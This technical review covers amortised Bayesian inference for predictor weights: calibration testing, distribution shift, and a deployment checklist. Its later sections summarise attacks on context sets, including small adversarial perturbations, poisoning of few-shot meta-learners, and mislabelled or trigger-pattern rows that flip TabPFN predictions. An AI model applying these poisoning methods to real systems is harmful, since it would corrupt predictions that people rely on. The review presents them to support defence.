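Across 88 tasks in *In-Context Parametric Inference*, encoders that output a single weight setting did better overall than amortised posteriors. The table shows why this isn't evidence against Bayesian averaging itself. It compares the best amortised posterior and the best amortised single estimate with Langevin Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that Mittal and colleagues ran separately on each dataset with several chains.

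| Problem | Amortised posterior | Amortised single estimate | Langevin sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 100 inputs (squared error) | 22.9 | 28.1 | 14.5 |
| Nonlinear regression, 25 inputs (squared error) | 95.7 | 96.9 | 80.2 |
| Two-layer tanh network, 2 inputs, 5 classes (% correct) | 64.7 | 89.0 | 87.9 |
| Two-layer ReLU network, 25 inputs, 5 classes (% correct) | 53.0 | 61.7 | 63.6 |

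Averaging over good posterior samples beat the single estimate on three of these four problems, and by a wide margin in regression. In the linear case, Langevin sampling matched the exact posterior's error of 14.5. The encoders achieved only part of this improvement, and on the deeper classifiers their posteriors did far worse than a single estimate. The comparison slightly favours the amortised posteriors, because the table reports the best of nine training methods for them and the best of two for the single estimates.

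Mittal and colleagues suggest that the many equivalent peaks of a network's posterior are a fundamental obstacle, because a flexible $q$ uses its capacity to represent redundant solutions. They recommend hybrid methods that treat only some of the weights as uncertain, and this favours designs like VERSA for larger predictors. A developer should train an encoder that outputs a single estimate of the weights as a baseline, and require the distribution over weights to beat it on log predictive density as well as accuracy.

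### Decisions that the uncertainty can drive

The simplest use is **abstaining**, where the system passes a case to a person instead of answering. Suppose a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a referral. The system should refer every case in which the most likely class has an averaged probability below 90 per cent. This rule depends on total uncertainty, because the source of the uncertainty doesn't affect a decision that has to be made now. It therefore refers both cases in the classification tables.

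The source of the uncertainty does matter in **active learning**, where the system can select which inputs to have labelled. Labelling more examples like the first case would help little, because the predictors already agree. The second case is worth labelling because the label would show which predictors are wrong. Depeweg and colleagues show that the mutual information at an input equals the expected reduction in the weight posterior's entropy from learning that input's label. In the one-weight example at $x=3$, both equal $\tfrac12\ln(57/21)=0.50$ nats.

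They tested this on three problems with complicated noise, choosing inputs either by mutual information or by total entropy. In the third, an agent moves through a simulated environment that sends it back when it crosses one edge. The table gives the log-likelihood on test data after 150 rounds of labelling (higher is better).

| Problem | Mutual information | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that varies with the input | −1.79 | −1.92 |
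| Labels in two separate groups | −2.04 | −2.06 |
| Simulated environment | 1.18 | 0.57 |

The split helped on the first and third problems. On the second, both scores rose in the same regions, so they led to similar choices.

A weakness of choosing inputs to label by mutual information is that it can favour extreme ones. In the one-weight example, a label gives 0.02 nats of information about the weight at $x=0.5$, 0.50 at $x=3$ and 1.50 at $x=10$, so the system would always choose the most extreme input available. That label is the most informative only if the straight-line model still holds at that input. Limiting the candidates to inputs that the system will actually face reduces the risk of choosing one where the model fails.

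High epistemic uncertainty can also warn that an input is unlike the training data, but the warning is only as reliable as the posterior. In the two-weight example, the mean-field posterior gave the unfamiliar input $(1,-1)$ the same standard deviation as the familiar one, so no threshold on its uncertainty could have separated them.

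## Checking calibration under normal, shifted and tampered data

Abstaining, active learning and warnings about unfamiliar inputs work only if the reported uncertainty is right, and training doesn't ensure that. Testing should start with held-out tasks from the same source as the training tasks, because a system that fails on those isn't worth testing on shifted or tampered data.

### Held-out tasks

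The test tasks must be whole tasks that were not used in meta-training or in choosing $\beta$, the prior or the architecture. For each task, the encoder takes the context set as input, and the tester scores the averaged predictions against the $n$ target labels.

The **log predictive density** per label is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y_i\mid x_i,w^{(k)})\Big).$$

Suppose one two-class model gives the true labels of three images probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4. Both get two of the three right, but the first has a mean log-likelihood of −0.88 nats and the second −0.54, because the first model's confident mistake adds −2.30 nats to its total before averaging. The measure depends on both accuracy and calibration, so a low score could reflect a problem with either. No particular value counts as a pass, so the score needs to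 be compared with baselines, such as an encoder that outputs a single weight setting and a model fitted separately to each task.

**Interval coverage** is the usual check for regression. Simulate many labels for each target input, including the noise, and take their 5th and 95th percentiles as the limits $l_i$ and $u_i$ of a 90 per cent interval. Coverage is the share of true labels inside:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\left[l_i\le y_i\le u_i\right].$$

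In the one-weight example, the weight has a standard deviation of 0.447 after the first point. If an encoder gets the mean right but outputs a standard deviation of 0.1, its 90 per cent intervals at an input of 2 contain only 61 per cent of labels. If it outputs 1, they contain 99.9 per cent. Coverage shows whether intervals are too narrow or too wide, but not whether they are useful. An interval that ignores the input and spans the middle 90 per cent of all labels also has the right coverage, so the average width should be reported too.

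For classification, **expected calibration error** groups the predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the most likely class, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. One has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 51 are right, and the other has 40 with an average confidence of 0.70, of which 30 are right. The expected calibration error is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.05=0.08$. A classifier that gives every image the overall class frequencies has an error close to zero, although it has learned nothing about the images. Small samples inflate the error. With 20 predictions per bin and a confidence of 0.8, even a perfectly calibrated classifier has an average error of about 0.07.

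All three measures score predictions, so an encoder with collapsed weights can pass them. The spread across weight samples needs its own check.

### What an average over tasks hides

Average coverage can match its target even when the intervals miss far too many labels on some tasks. If 90 per cent intervals cover 93 per cent of the labels on nine tenths of the tasks and 63 per cent on the rest, their average coverage is exactly 90 per cent. Errors in confidence can cancel in the same way. If a classifier is always 80 per cent confident, but is right 95 per cent of the time on half the tasks and 65 per cent on the other half, its pooled calibration error is zero.

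Splitting the results by task is a natural remedy, but the choice of groups matters. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any single parameter value. In the one-weight example with one context point at an input of 1, the exact posterior's 90 per cent intervals contain the true slope in 93 per cent of datasets when it is 0, but in only 63 per cent when it is 3. The prior makes a slope of 3 unlikely, so the posterior pulls its estimate towards zero.

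Groups based on the context set avoid this problem. When the prior and likelihood are right, the exact posterior is calibrated within any group that depends only on what the encoder has read, such as the number of examples, the balance of classes or the range of inputs. Poor calibration in such a group is therefore evidence against the encoder or the model. Groups such as hospitals or customers are also worth checking, because errors harm the people in them, whatever the cause.

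The number of tasks limits the precision of all these figures. Target labels from one task share the same weights, so their errors are correlated, and 10,000 labels from 20 tasks can carry little more information than 20 independent observations. With 200 tasks and one label from each, a coverage estimate of 90 per cent has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. With several labels per task, resampling whole tasks gives a standard error that accounts for this correlation.

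### Results by context-set size

Under the exact posterior, the variance of any weight or prediction falls on average as examples arrive. It can rise for a single dataset, for instance when a new label contradicts the earlier ones, so the test checks the average across tasks. For each held-out task, the test gives the encoder nested context sets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 examples, keeps the target set fixed, and records the spread and coverage at each size.

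The next table shows why. All context inputs are 1, and the one-weight encoder was trained only on sets of five. It outputs the right mean for every set size, but the standard deviation is always the same.

| Context examples | Correct s.d. | Encoder's s.d. | Coverage of its 90% intervals for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.218 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.218 | 0.218 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.111 | 0.218 | 99.9% |

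The average coverage of 83 per cent combines two large errors in opposite directions, so it looks like only mild overconfidence. Encoders that average over examples without receiving the number of examples as an input are especially prone to these errors.

### Simulation-based calibration

Real tasks come without their true weights, so they can't show directly whether the weight distribution is right. Simulated tasks can. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced a general test, which works as follows for an encoder:

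1. Draw weights from the prior and use the predictor to simulate the labels of a context set.
2. Give the context set to the encoder and draw 99 weight settings from its output.
3. Compute the predictor's output at a fixed test input, once with the true weights and once with each of the 99 samples.
4. Record how many of the 99 outputs fall below the true one.
5. Repeat this for 1,000 simulated tasks and plot the ranks.

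If the encoder outputs the exact posterior, the true weights are one more draw from it, so every rank from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Each of ten bins should then hold about 100 of the 1,000 tasks, give or take 10. If a Gaussian posterior has half the correct standard deviation, about 52 per cent of the ranks fall in the two outermost bins instead of 20 per cent. A posterior that is too wide concentrates the ranks in the middle, and a biased one concentrates them at one end. *Bayesian Workflow* warns that fitting a model this many times takes a lot of computation, but an encoder needs only 1,000 passes.

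The test ranks function values because ranking individual weights can wrongly reject a good encoder. In the earlier predictor $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$, the settings $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ compute the same function. An encoder that always returns $(1,-1)$ predicts perfectly, but when the simulation uses $(-1,1)$, the true $w_1$ of $-1$ lies below every sample. The output at $x=1$ is 1 under both settings, so ranking outputs does not wrongly reject the encoder.

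Ranking function values can also miss an encoder that ignores the context set and returns the prior. The true weights and the samples then come from the same distribution, so the ranks are uniform. Ranking the log-likelihood of the context set as well exposes this failure, because the true weights fit those labels much better than draws from the prior do. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) is about how the choice of test quantities affects the check's sensitivity.

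The test also averages over the prior, so it can miss errors on unusual datasets. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the inference around one observed dataset. It draws parameters from the posterior for the real data, simulates further data from each draw, and tests whether the parameters' ranks among draws from the posterior given both datasets are uniform. One of the paper's three case studies used an amortised posterior for a neuroscience model. Both tests simulate from the assumed model, so neither can show whether that model describes the real tasks.

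### Three kinds of shift

An **unusual test input** comes with an ordinary context set, as when the one-weight predictor has to predict at $x=100$. The encoder's output should then be as good as usual, so any failure comes from the predictor, the prior or the form of the posterior. This doesn't apply if the encoder also receives the test input, because its own input is then unfamiliar too.

An **unusual context set** contains data unlike anything in meta-training, such as data with a slope of 8 when the prior on the slope is standard normal. The stated model still applies and its exact posterior is still well defined, but the encoder may output a different posterior.

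An **unfamiliar family of tasks** violates the model's assumptions. If the labels follow $wx^2$ instead of $wx$, each number in the context set may look ordinary, but even the exact posterior under the straight-line model would give misleading predictions.

An encoder gives no guarantee in the last two cases because of how amortisation is defined. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) defines an amortised method relative to one joint distribution of data and unknowns. The method has to approximate the posterior for datasets from that distribution, but not for others. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for amortised inference, explains that on unfamiliar data an encoder, unlike Markov chain Monte Carlo, can drift away from the posterior of the stated model and output a distribution that reflects its training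 data and architecture. That distribution may not correspond to any Bayesian update, so its width has no clear interpretation.

### Unusual test inputs under nearly exact inference

Accurate inference doesn't guarantee good predictions on unusual test inputs. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) compared networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo against networks trained ordinarily with weight decay. The Bayesian ResNet-20 was over 5 percentage points more accurate on normal CIFAR-10 images, but on heavily pixelated images its accuracy was 44 per cent, against 69 per cent for ordinary training. In another test, using a small convolutional network trained on MNIST digits, one Bayesian version fell to the level of random guessing on brightened and foggy digits, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90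 per cent.

Izmailov and colleagues trace the problem to inputs that never vary in training. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always zero, so the first-layer weights attached to them have no effect on the likelihood. If these weights are independent under the prior, their posterior equals their prior. When noise brightens a corner at test time, random weights multiply it and disturb the later layers. Weight decay pulls the same weights to zero, so an ordinary network ignores the corner. The same problem arises for any linear combination of pixels that is always zero in the training data.

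Adding a second input to the one-weight example reproduces the first part of this. If that input is always zero in training, its weight keeps the distribution $\mathcal N(0,1)$. At the test input $(3,2)$, the mean prediction is still 2.97, but the standard deviation due to the weights rises from 0.65 to 2.10. This is a sensible warning for a linear predictor, but in a ReLU network the average prediction also changes, which can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

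Cooling the posterior to a temperature of 0.01 helped against some kinds of noise but made little difference on average. A prior with low variance in the directions in which the training inputs don't vary worked better. Izmailov and colleagues propose a second prior, which limits the sum of the weights and protects against corruptions that shift the average brightness.

An encoder trained on the ELBO has the same problem, because the KL penalty is lowest when weights with no effect on the data keep their prior. Learning the prior may not help. If a pixel is black in every meta-training task, the variance of its weight never affects the objective, so training can leave it at its initial value, which the developer has to set low by hand.

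The protocol corrupts the target inputs at several strengths and leaves the context set unchanged. It records accuracy, log predictive density and the spread across weight samples at each strength. The worst outcome is that accuracy falls but uncertainty does not increase.

### Detecting an unfamiliar context set

Most encoders compress the context set into a short vector before they output the weight distribution. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) uses such summaries to detect when the model is wrong for new data. It compares the summaries of new data with those of the training simulations using the maximum mean discrepancy, the sample-based distance that Hayashi and Suzuki used in training. In an experiment on inferring two means, this distance and the posterior error were both low when the model was right, and both grew as the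 prior moved further from the one used in training.

The alarm's ability to detect problems depends on what information the summaries retain. Two summaries are enough to infer two means, but a network with only two could not detect that the noise was wrong. Networks with extra summaries behaved very differently.

The one-weight encoder shows why, because its output depends on the data only through $\sum x^2$ and $\sum xy$. Two points at $x=1$ with labels 0.8 and 0.8 give the totals 2 and 1.6, and so do two points at $x=1$ with labels 5.8 and −4.2. The encoder therefore returns the same posterior for both pairs, with mean 0.71 and standard deviation 0.33, although the second pair's labels are far too spread out for a noise level of 0.5. Adding $\sum y^2$ to the summary would distinguish the pairs, since it is 1.28 for the first and 51.28 for the second.

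A developer can set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the distances for held-out tasks, which flags about one ordinary dataset in a hundred. A flag doesn't prove that the posterior is wrong, since the encoder may still produce an accurate posterior for an unusual dataset.

**Importance sampling** checks the posterior itself. Each weight sample receives the importance weight

$$r_k=\frac{p(D\mid w^{(k)})\,p(w^{(k)})}{q(w^{(k)}\mid D)},$$

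and the efficiency is $(\sum_kr_k)^2/(K\sum_kr_k^2)$. It equals 1 when $q$ is exact, because all the importance weights are then equal. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) reports an efficiency of 0.006 per cent for an input designed to mislead its network, which clearly exposed the failure.

This check becomes harder to use as the number of uncertain weights grows. If $q$ is Gaussian and 20 per cent too wide, the efficiency is 95 per cent for one weight but only 0.06 per cent for 151 independent weights. A low efficiency is therefore meaningful only when compared with the efficiency on ordinary tasks. Even a high efficiency isn't conclusive, because importance sampling can't reveal a peak that $q$ never samples.

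### Self-consistency training

Training can also prepare an encoder for unfamiliar data. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(D)=\log p(D\mid w)+\log p(w)-\log p(w\mid D),$$

and the left-hand side doesn't depend on $w$. With the exact posterior, the right-hand side must therefore be the same for every weight setting. In the one-weight example it is always −2.63. If the encoder outputs the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.218, the right-hand side is −3.41 at the mean and −1.83 at a weight 0.2 higher.

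In *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) use the variance of this quantity across samples as an extra loss. Computing it doesn't require the true parameters, so the encoder can train on real datasets as well as simulated ones. They prove that, with a known likelihood, only the exact posterior minimises the loss, whichever datasets it is computed on. In principle, then, adding the loss doesn't sacrifice accuracy for robustness.

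The method was first tested on estimating the mean of a ten-dimensional Gaussian, with 1,024 simulated training examples centred on zero. When the observations were centred on 2 or more, the standard encoder's posterior collapsed to zero variance, so it was most confident where it was wrong. Adding the loss on 32 observations without known parameters gave almost perfect posteriors, even far from both sets of training data. Four such observations were enough for a clear improvement.

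A second test used annual numbers of air passengers flying from 15 European countries to the United States. The standard encoder was highly inaccurate for many countries. After training with the loss on data from eight countries, it agreed closely with a slow reference method for 14 of the 15. The gains were smaller when a network had to estimate the likelihood.

These encoders were trained on forward KL, which never evaluates the likelihood of a real dataset. ELBO training does, and the ELBO is the average of the quantity whose variance Mishra and colleagues penalise. Including varied real datasets in ELBO training should therefore give part of the benefit. None of the experiments inferred neural network weights, whose exact posterior is much harder to match because hidden units are interchangeable.

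Another option is to train on data with artificial outliers, as *BayesFlow 2* describes. This reduces accuracy somewhat on clean data but lets the encoder tolerate far more contamination. Neither method covers every shift, and Mittal and colleagues found in their misspecification tests that training on the wrong source can make results worse.

### Tampered context sets

The context set determines the weights, so anyone who can alter an example in it can alter the predictor without retraining or access to the encoder. In the one-weight example, changing the second label from 2.2 to 5 moves the posterior mean from 0.99 to 2.06, almost five standard deviations. The standard deviation stays at 0.218, so the uncertainty from even a perfect encoder would not reveal the change.

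#### Small changes to the data

In *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023) searched for small changes to an observation that would most alter an encoder's posterior. They tested six simulators with 10,000 held-out observations each. On all but a simple linear Gaussian problem, these changes moved the posterior several orders of magnitude further, in KL divergence, than random changes of the same size.

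The posterior should change somewhat when the data change. But parameters drawn from the posterior for the altered observation produced data that matched neither that observation nor the original, so the encoder had failed. The changes that made one encoder fail were also largely different from those that made another fail. The posteriors did not become more uncertain in response, and stronger changes made them overconfident around the wrong parameters.

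Their defence penalises the encoder's sensitivity to its input. For a small change $\delta$ to the data, the KL divergence between the old and new posteriors is approximately $\tfrac12\delta^\top I\delta$, where $I$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly $\log q$ changes with the data. The penalty is the sum of this matrix's diagonal entries. It reduced the effect of the attacks about as well as training on altered examples, with up to a tenth of the computation. Training took four times as long as without a defence, however. Combining several encoders or adding noise to the training data barely helped.

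The defended posteriors were often too wide, but they usually still covered the true parameters. The method can't avoid this widening, because an exact posterior has to be sensitive to the data. In the one-weight example, the exact posterior's Fisher information for the second label is 3.05, and reducing that to zero would mean ignoring the label. Gloeckler and colleagues studied forward-KL encoders for scientific simulators and left amortised variational inference to future work.

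#### Few-shot image classifiers

In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) tested a system closer to VERSA. Its encoder reads a context set and adapts both a feature extractor and a classifier, but outputs single values instead of a distribution. The researchers altered 20 per cent of the context images in each class by amounts too small to notice. The table shows accuracy on new, unaltered images.

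| Dataset | Clean context set (%) | Altered context set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.5 | 7.2 |
| Flowers | 89.1 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST | 90.3 | 68.9 |

These attacks required full access to the model and transferred poorly to a model with a different feature extractor. On CIFAR-100, with half the context images altered, accuracy fell from 54.5 to 3.6 per cent on the original model but only from 40.1 to 28.9 per cent on the other. Keeping the encoder private therefore gives some protection, though a loss of 11.2 percentage points is still serious. The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the classifier became less certain.

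#### Tabular models that predict from context

Prior-fitted networks such as TabPFN are vulnerable in the same way. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, replaced one context row with a mislabelled copy of the row to be predicted. Across 30 datasets with up to 2,400 context rows, this reversed 65 per cent of the correct predictions made by TabPFN and 53 per cent of those made by TabICL, another prior-fitted network. Three copies reversed almost all the correct predictions. Performance on other rows hardly changed, so monitoring overall accuracy would not reveal the attack.

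TabPFN's uncertainty rose only slightly, and only under the weakest attack. In cases where one copy reversed its prediction, TabPFN gave the true label an average probability of 89 per cent before the attack and the wrong label 77 per cent afterwards. With three copies, it gave the wrong label 96 per cent.

Alparslan describes this as sound inference from forged evidence. Copies carrying the true label reversed almost no predictions, and genuine duplicates in the context protected a row. Ordinary training is also vulnerable. One altered row reversed 98.7 per cent of a random forest's correct predictions, but only 1.8 per cent for logistic regression, which was less accurate to begin with. An altered context row, however, takes effect immediately, and the attacker can delete it afterwards.

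The effect of tampering depends heavily on how much freedom the attacker has. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of tampering on two network intrusion datasets, with 2,000 context rows. Altering ten rows to link an artificial pattern to the label "harmless" made at least 95.9 per cent of malicious traffic with that pattern pass as harmless, while accuracy on other traffic barely changed. Changing labels without such a pattern was much less effective. Choosing which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context had no systematic effect, but the paper tested only one way of choosing them, and both datasets were easy.

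Indiscriminate tampering also tends to do less harm than a targeted attack. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the most damaging of three attacks on the context lowered TabPFN's average score over 49 datasets from 0.854 to 0.828. The same attack lowered the score of XGBoost, a standard tree-based method, by more, from 0.828 to 0.782.

### Tampered test inputs

An attacker who can't change the context set may still control the test input. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, altered credit applications within realistic limits. The share of positive cases that TabPFN identified fell from 59.7 to 9.0 per cent, and XGBoost's share fell from 67.9 to 10.3 per cent. Their defence changes only the context, replacing some rows with altered versions that keep the correct labels. On the credit data it raised the result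 under attack from 9.9 to 41.2 per cent, about half of what the best conventional model achieved after training on altered examples.

Averaging over weights does not reliably protect a network against tampered inputs. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) offers a theoretical argument for robustness and encouraging experiments, but the guarantee holds only for infinitely wide networks. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that real Bayesian neural networks were highly vulnerable even when their weights were sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and they identified errors in earlier work that had reported robustness. Simple attacks also defeated attempts to use the networks' uncertainty to detect altered inputs. High uncertainty may still catch accidental errors, but it is not a dependable defence against deliberate tampering.

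### Protecting the context set

Alparslan recommends controlling who can write to the source of the context, recording which rows each prediction used, and checking the context before every prediction. Searching the context for near-duplicates of the test input that have conflicting labels catches the simplest attack.

A more general check is to leave out each context example in turn and predict its label from the rest. In the one-weight example, the genuine label of 2.2 lies 0.9 standard deviations from the prediction based on the first point, while the altered label of 5 lies 3.6 away. The check needs one encoder pass per example, which takes little compute for a small context set.

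The check fails against coordinated changes. If the context contains three copies of the altered point, each copy lies only 0.8 standard deviations from the prediction based on the others. The genuine first point now lies 3.2 standard deviations away, so the check would flag the only unaltered example. Records of where each example came from are the better defence against such changes.

### A checklist and a fallback

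Before release, a developer should confirm the following on held-out tasks:

- The log predictive density beats that of an encoder with a single weight setting.
- Coverage or calibration error is acceptable for every context-set size and every important group of tasks, not just on average.
- Uncertainty falls as the context set grows.
- The ranks from simulation-based calibration are uniform, both for function values and for the log-likelihood of the context set.
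- Uncertainty rises when corrupted test inputs make accuracy fall.
- Altering a few context examples doesn't produce confident errors that the input checks miss.

Once the model is in use, each new context set needs a check of its summary, a leave-one-out check, and a few gradient steps on the ELBO to see how much the ELBO rises. The thresholds for these checks should come from the same quantities measured on held-out tasks.

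When a check fails, the system can spend more computation on that dataset. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) accepts the encoder's output when diagnostics pass, tries importance sampling when they don't, and finally runs Markov chain Monte Carlo from the encoder's samples. Running the slow method on every dataset in its experiments would have taken about 10 days of GPU time. For a posterior over network weights, a similar sequence is:

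1. Check where the context examples came from, and remove any that have no trustworthy source.
2. Refine the encoder's posterior by gradient steps on the ELBO until it stops rising, then repeat the failed check.
3. If the check still fails, refit the posterior from scratch with mean-field inference, or with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo if the predictor is small. Importance sampling is a cheaper alternative when only a few weights are uncertain.
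4. If the refitted posterior fails as well, withhold the prediction and pass the case to a person.

The last step is necessary because refitting corrects only the encoder's errors, not faults in the data or the model.
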